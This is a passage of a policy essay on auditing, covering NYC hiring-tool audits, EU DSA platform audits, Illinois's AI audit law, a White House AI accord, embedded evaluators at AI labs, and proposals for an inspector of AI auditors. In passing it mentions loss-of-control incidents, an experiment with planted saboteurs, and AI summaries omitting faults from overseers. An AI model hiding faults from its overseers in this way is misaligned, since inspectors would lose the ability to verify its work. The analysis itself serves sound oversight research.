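A larger study shows that employers do publish some bad results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits if each tool and job is counted separately. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, so this figure is not directly comparable with the nine in 386.

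The city does not appear to keep a public collection of audits, and the search took hundreds of hours. An outsider needs the original report to check for altered results, but some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new year's at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues made permanent copies, though one report disappeared before they had saved it properly.

The reports also left out information that a second auditor would need:

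| Missing or unclear information | How common |
|---|---|
| When the employer first used the tool | 86% of audits |
| Race or sex of some applicants | 83% of audits |
| Which job the tool was for | 62% of audits |
| Whether the data came from real applicants | 9% of reports |
| Name of the auditor | 3.4% of audits |

Missing data on applicants can reverse a result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the ratio would fall to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when they divided the missing applicants among the groups in proportion to the known ones. The true figure could be lower still, since tools would rarely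 reject every applicant whose details are missing.

Outsiders can check some of the arithmetic in published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found reports in which the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the group with the highest selection rate, as the law requires. The researchers published their data and code, so anyone can repeat these checks. However, outsiders cannot replay the original audits, because the law requires employers to publish only a summary and not the applicants' records.

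Reading the reports also exposed a fault that a replay would miss. Auditors may use invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on such data. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to favour no group, so both the audit and a replay would probably find no bias even if the tool were biased against real applicants.

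In other reports, different employers posted identical figures for what seemed to be the same tool. This may be legitimate, since the law lets employers pool their data, though Gerchick and colleagues could not establish the cause in every case. But readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

Even with complete records, two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same employer. The city's rules list the figures an auditor must calculate, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. They also leave the auditor to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

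Competitors have also reviewed one another's published audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits conducted under the law and listed data reliability among the problems they found. Both work for Eticas, an auditing company that built software for the same market. Their review resembles a peer cross-audit, but nobody commissioned it, and it could examine only what employers had chosen to publish.

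In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised the responsible department for mishandling complaints and inaccurately reviewing employers' compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI audits hiring tools under the law, so stricter enforcement could bring it business. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)).

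### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Article 37 sets three main conditions for independence. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must not sell the company other services related to the audited matters from 12 months before the audit until 12 months after it. No auditor may audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years. The platforms still choose and pay their auditors. The first audits covered a period that began in 2023, so the ten-year limit can't force a platform to change auditors until about 2033.

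The first reports, covering 19 services, came out at the end of 2024. Almost all the companies relied on just three auditors, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. EY audited at least ten of the services, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search, according to the reports cited in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). KPMG audited TikTok. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* also names Deloitte and FTI Consulting, and notes that most of these firms have experience mainly in financial and sustainability audits.

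The headline results look severe. In the first round, every service except Wikipedia received a negative opinion overall. In the second, KPMG counted 19 negative opinions, one positive (Stripchat) and one positive with comments (Snapchat). But a single failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Results for individual duties, from KPMG (2026), were much better:

| Conclusion on a duty | First round | Second round |
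|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

If an audit covered 40 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, 92% of services would fail overall. The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of how well a company did. The improvement between rounds is also hard to interpret, because platforms may have complied better or auditors may have become more lenient, as critics suspect of the PCAOB's inspectors. Several new services also joined in the second round. KPMG is itself one of the auditors.

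The DSA's vaguest and most important duties are to assess and reduce risks to society, such as harm to public health or elections. In the first round, most conclusions on these duties were positive or positive with comments, and only X received any negative ones, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Auditors mainly checked whether each platform had a formal process for assessing risk and whether its paperwork was consistent, much as Andersen's peer reviewers had concentrated on internal procedures. X may have been worse than the other platforms, or its auditor may have been stricter. To find out, a second firm would have to audit X, or X's auditor would have to audit another platform on the same terms.

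Auditors also declined to give an opinion on four companies that the European Commission was investigating over these duties. This avoids prejudging the investigation, but it removes a useful test of the auditors. If the auditors had given opinions, outsiders could have compared them with the Commission's eventual decisions, much as they would check whether an auditor found a planted fault.

The EU's detailed rules include mandatory templates meant to make the reports comparable, as EU Reporter explains. But companies used different reporting periods in the first round, which Tech Policy Press says made comparison impossible. Some also set their own benchmarks for compliance, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, so two firms can both conclude "positive" on the same duty and mean different things. For rules on influencers who advertise products, DSA Observatory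 found that auditors lacked shared expectations about what to test.

DSA reports give outsiders more information than New York's do. X (2025) published an 86-page report whose appendix lists the auditor's test procedures, with their timing and results. A reader can judge whether a procedure suited the duty being audited and notice tests that the auditor left out. But the public versions omit confidential material, and outsiders cannot re-score a test from its description alone.

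An outsider can also test some features of a platform directly, for example by opening an account to see whether it offers a feed without profiling. The feature may have changed since the audit, so the tester needs to know when the auditor checked it. Where no direct test is possible, comparing documents can still reveal contradictions. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) tested whether Instagram's disclosures under the DSA were consistent, using its transparency reports, risk assessment and audit report. A contradiction would show that at least one document was wrong, but documents that agree may all repeat the same error.

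## Rules for AI auditors at the end of 2026

New York City's audit law covers hiring software, and the EU's covers large online platforms. The rules for auditors of the most capable AI models are newer and leave more to the developers. At the end of 2026 they are an Illinois law whose audits start in 2028, a voluntary accord under which six companies are hiring auditors, and agreements between individual developers and evaluators. There is also a draft federal bill.

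### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires an annual audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

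The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The rule covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that crosses these thresholds after that date has 90 days to comply.

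The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, not whether its models are safe. The Act requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds. Suppose its framework promises forty break-in exercises with one attempt at each. An auditor who confirms that the developer ran them can truthfully report compliance, even if five attempts at each would have revealed a dangerous skill.

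The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act's definitions don't cover "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it is unclear whether the term includes a consulting contract or heavy use of the developer's products, such as Accenture's use of Claude Code. Even with a fixed fee, the auditor still has a reason to want the developer to hire it again the next year.

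Under the Illinois Act, an auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models. It doesn't need a licence, so the developer is the first to judge whether it is competent. The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditors lack the detailed set of such standards that financial auditors have. If the profession comes to accept a standard, it could become legally binding in Illinois without another vote by the legislature.

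Illinois neither certifies auditors nor limits how long a firm can audit the same developer. Gujarat did both before its reform, and its audits were still unreliable.

Levi and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become legally required. A trial would help a developer find and fix problems early, but it could also help the developer find a lenient auditor. Suppose a developer has a serious compliance fault, and each of three auditors independently has a 60% chance of reporting it. If the developer tries all three in private, there is a 78% chance that at least one will not report the fault, and the developer can hire that one for the official audit.

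### What Illinois officials will see

The Illinois audit report must list the people who worked on the audit, describe their methods and the information they reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Most of the evaluation reports that *Audit Cards* examined disclosed less. The signature should also let readers see whether the same person leads a developer's audit year after year, unless the developer redacts the name.

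Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

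The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general also receive the redacted version. The Illinois General Assembly exempted full reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests, so it foresaw that officials might obtain them. But the audit provisions give officials no right to demand either, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors work from the auditor's own file.

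The audit file may contain little. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to work on the premises and forbid it to take notes, make copies or keep documents. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could also leave the auditor with nothing to show a second party who wants to repeat the work. The two sides could solve this by leaving the transcripts with the developer and putting hashes of them in the audit report.

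A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the Act's penalties, and all of them fall on developers, so the Act adds nothing to the auditor's loss if caught (F in the inspection game). An auditor who invents results may still face a lawsuit for fraud or breach of contract.

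The Act could unintentionally produce some evidence about auditors. Developers must tell the state within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident, such as a death that results from losing control of a model. Officials will therefore hold both the incident reports and the redacted audits, and could check what the last auditor had concluded about the controls that failed. This resembles judging financial auditors by how often their clients later correct their accounts. Such incidents should be rare, so the comparison will provide little evidence about an auditor whose clients have had none. From January 2029, the agency must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the Act, where it could propose inspections of auditors.

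The law also protects employees who report dangers, but according to Morrison Foerster this protection binds developers and covers people who handle safety risks, so an auditor's staff probably fall outside it. This is a gap, since concerns raised by a partner inside the audit firm ended the KPMG scheme.

### Hiring under the White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

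Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company promises. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. Second, an internal team confirms that this monitoring works. Third, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

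Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it is not legally binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The accord allows for its steps to become law later. At the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

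*AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026 each company should have hired its auditor, formed its internal safety team and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish.

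The auditor may therefore arrive a month before the standards it is supposed to audit against. An experienced auditor could improve the standards by criticising a draft. But Desai warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped to design the controls it reviews. An auditor that advised on the standards in January and then judged them for the rest of the year would have this conflict. The company could avoid it by taking advice from a different firm.

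The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, so they will help write the criteria they are audited against. The government's role is less clear. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, knows how auditors can fail because he chaired the SEC when it fined KPMG in 2019, but the accord doesn't give the task force the power to inspect an auditor's files.

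### Licensed auditors in a federal draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), dated 2 June, would assign the auditing to licensed firms, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither Illinois nor the accord licenses auditors. A licensing body can reject an unqualified firm before it does any harm, and if the body can also withdraw licences, an auditor that does bad work would lose its future business with every developer.

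Under the draft, an IVO would check compliance, as in Illinois, but would also assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. In the example of the break-in exercises, the IVO would have to decide whether one attempt at each was enough.

That conclusion would be more useful to the public, but harder to check. Two people comparing a list of promised tests with a list of completed ones should get the same answer. They may honestly disagree about whether the tests were adequate, just as METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a model had crossed an early-warning threshold. A licence shows that an auditor met a standard when it applied, not that a particular judgement was sound. It may also be weak evidence of honesty, as Gujarat's certified audit teams showed.

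A federal law could replace the Illinois audits. Developers can comply with the state's Act by following a federal rule that the agency has designated as equivalent, but the rule must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. According to Morrison Foerster, the California and New York laws have no such condition. Congress could also override state laws. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its Act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

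### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2028, the agreements that evaluators negotiate with developers will matter more than any law. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compares the six METR staff working inside the company to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights.

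Like bank examiners, METR works on the premises and sees confidential records. But a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR has the right to publish its current report without a veto, but Anthropic could still refuse it access for the next one.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays matter more in AI than in accounting because a company may have replaced the model by the time the public reads about it.

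OpenAI has four assessors, so it is well placed to learn how closely two auditors agree. It can't learn this from separate scopes, because no two assessors do the same work. Two of them could run a few of the same tests and seal their results before comparing them. METR works at both companies, which lets it compare their controls but leaves fewer reviewers with no ties to METR to check its work.

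AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. The forum is a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, so evaluators wrote the standard for their own trade, as accountants did before 2002. Common conditions would help a small evaluator, which can point to them when a developer offers worse terms. They would help much less if the developer could turn to an evaluator that has not adopted the standard.

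The federal draft is not law, and AEF-1 applies only where an evaluator and a developer adopt it. The table compares the other four arrangements.

| | Illinois law, from 2028 | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The company | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | OpenAI, by agreement with each assessor |
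| Who pays | The developer may, but not according to the result | Not specified | METR took no payment for its October assessment | Unclear |
| Tenure limit | None | None | None known | None known |
| Replay by a second party | None | None | None known | None known |
| Who sets the sampling rate | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who inspects the auditor | Nobody | Nobody, though a board committee receives the auditor's reports | Nobody | Nobody |
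| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing required | METR's report, with narrow redactions | The assessors' reports, with redactions and possibly a delay |

The middle rows are empty because all four arrangements regulate the relationship between auditor and developer, covering access, payment and publication. None provides for a third party to check whether the auditor did good work.

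### Proposals for an inspector

Brundage and colleagues propose filling this gap with a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards. The nonprofit could revoke auditors' accreditation or punish them in other ways, and would need enough freedom to change its methods as fast as the industry changes. A separate accreditation programme would offer several grades of certificate, with endorsements for specialities, so a firm might qualify to test for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

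Several people who wrote the proposal have a stake in it. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose work the new body would inspect, and of UL Solutions, a commercial testing company. Mandatory audits would bring these organisations more work, while inspection by the new body would make that work riskier. Their support for inspection is therefore better evidence of sincerity than their support for mandatory audits.

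The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they can provide. The first matches the best current practice, in which the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to move soon to the second, which requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any major deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels impossible for now and want developers to run pilots.

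These levels would have exposed the weakness in EY's audits of Wirecard, because readers could have seen that EY was relying on documents from the client. But a level describes only the kind of evidence an auditor had, so a careless auditor with excellent access could still issue a false pass at a high level. The levels would therefore make an inspector more necessary.

Other parts of the proposal would make inspection easier. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible, which any replay requires. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming results on tests the company selected. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. In some cases regulators would receive the full report, which Illinois doesn't guarantee.

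In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) are more concerned about who writes the standards. They argue that publishing one set of audit standards after another can do harm, because the standards will conflict, go out of date and have little effect. They propose a permanent board that keeps revising audit methods, modeled on those in aviation, nuclear power and financial accounting. A standards board and an inspector do different jobs, though the PCAOB does both. Without standards, an inspector can only judge an auditor's work against its own opinion of good work, which the auditor can dispute. If the auditing trade agrees on standards before 2028, Illinois will have standards but no inspector.

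*Assessing AI* (2025), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, classifies assessments by their breadth and the assessor's independence. An inspector should likewise ask first whether an audit was broad and independent enough for its purpose. A narrow test by a company's own contractor may be fine for fixing a bug but useless for assuring the public.

Desai also wants auditors to face independent quality review and to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins. She is right that the accord's text leaves out the things she lists. But her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if customers came to demand accreditation, which is a reason to ask whether accreditation would measure good auditing or mainly favour firms that already have the certificates.

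### Cost and secrecy

An inspector would make every audit more expensive, by an amount that depends on how much of the work it repeats. Suppose it employs four specialists at $300,000 each and replays 20 evaluations a year for each of six developers, at $6,000 per replay. The total is $1.92 million, or $320,000 per developer. That is about 0.06% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that Illinois requires to have an audit. METR's AI analysis of the Hugging Face break-in cost $400,000, so repeating long investigations would probably cost far more, and the inspector would have to check those by sampling transcripts.

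Desai makes a better version of the cost argument, that smaller developers may be unable to afford the process at all. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting developers below a revenue threshold, but this also means that a small company with a dangerous model needs no audit.

The Illinois agency can already divide the cost of administering the Act among the large developers, and lawmakers could add an inspector's budget to that charge. Developers would then pay for inspections without choosing the inspector or saving money when the inspector did less work.

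Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because each additional person who sees a developer's unreleased models and security arrangements might leak them. An inspector who visits every developer would also be an attractive target for spies. But replaying an evaluation needn't spread information far. The inspector can work on the developer's premises under the same restrictions as the auditor, and most of the checking requires only the tests and transcripts, not the model's parameters.

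For material that is too sensitive even for this, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see it on site, or having an AI system summarise it. On-site access is safer for audit quality, because an AI summary can leave out the fault an inspector is looking for, as in Anthropic's experiment with planted saboteurs.

### Too few experts

Inspectors would have to come from the same small pool as auditors. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks. Four specialists who each work 46 weeks a year could do six such assessments in that year. If they became inspectors instead, the field would lose roughly one assessment a year for each company that signed the accord.

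Inspection would take scarce experts away from the field, but much of the work doesn't need them. An ordinary software engineer can check hashes, draw a random sample and re-run code. Experts are needed to judge whether the auditor left out an important risk, and perhaps to rebuild a few tests. An inspector with one expert and three engineers would take far fewer experts from the field than one with four experts.

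The scarcity of auditors also makes them harder to punish. Even Germany's ban on EY spared the firm's existing clients, and an AI inspector overseeing only five firms would face more pressure to be lenient. If each firm can do two audits a year, revoking one accreditation leaves capacity for eight audits, enough for six developers, but revoking three leaves capacity for only four. Auditors could conclude that the inspector would never ban several firms at once. Smaller penalties would be more credible, such as a fine for each false result or a ban on the lead auditor instead of the firm.

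### Capture and slow standards

Any body that inspects AI evaluators depends on someone else. One run by the evaluators themselves would be as lenient as accountants' peer reviews often were. A government body can lose its leaders and budget when politics change, as the PCAOB did in 2025 and 2026. The nonprofit that Brundage and colleagues propose would face pressure from the industry, because it would hire from it, and from the government, because it would need approval for its standards.

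Careful design can make some tasks hard to corrupt, but it can't remove this risk. If auditors seal their files before a public random draw selects the sample, an official who wants to protect a friendly firm has nothing to leak or adjust. A fixed levy on developers would protect the budget better than an annual vote. Judging what an auditor failed to test can't be made mechanical, so it would help if reviewers from several organisations did it and the inspector published their disagreements.

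Critics of regulation also argue that official standards can't keep up with AI. An official list of dangerous skills to test could be out of date before the first Illinois audit. Manheim and colleagues' standing board is one answer, but constantly revising the standards would make audits from different years harder to compare. The AICPA, which ran the old peer reviews, has tried another approach with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. Desai reports that they now offer a combined assessment that includes new technical tests every quarter. She calls this promising but adds that better methods alone can't guarantee credible results.

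The objection is strongest against rules about which tests to run, because rules about how to check an auditor go out of date more slowly. A requirement to seal every transcript, let an outsider draw 20 evaluations out of 200 and disclose who paid for the audit would work equally well for next year's models, whatever the evaluations then contain.
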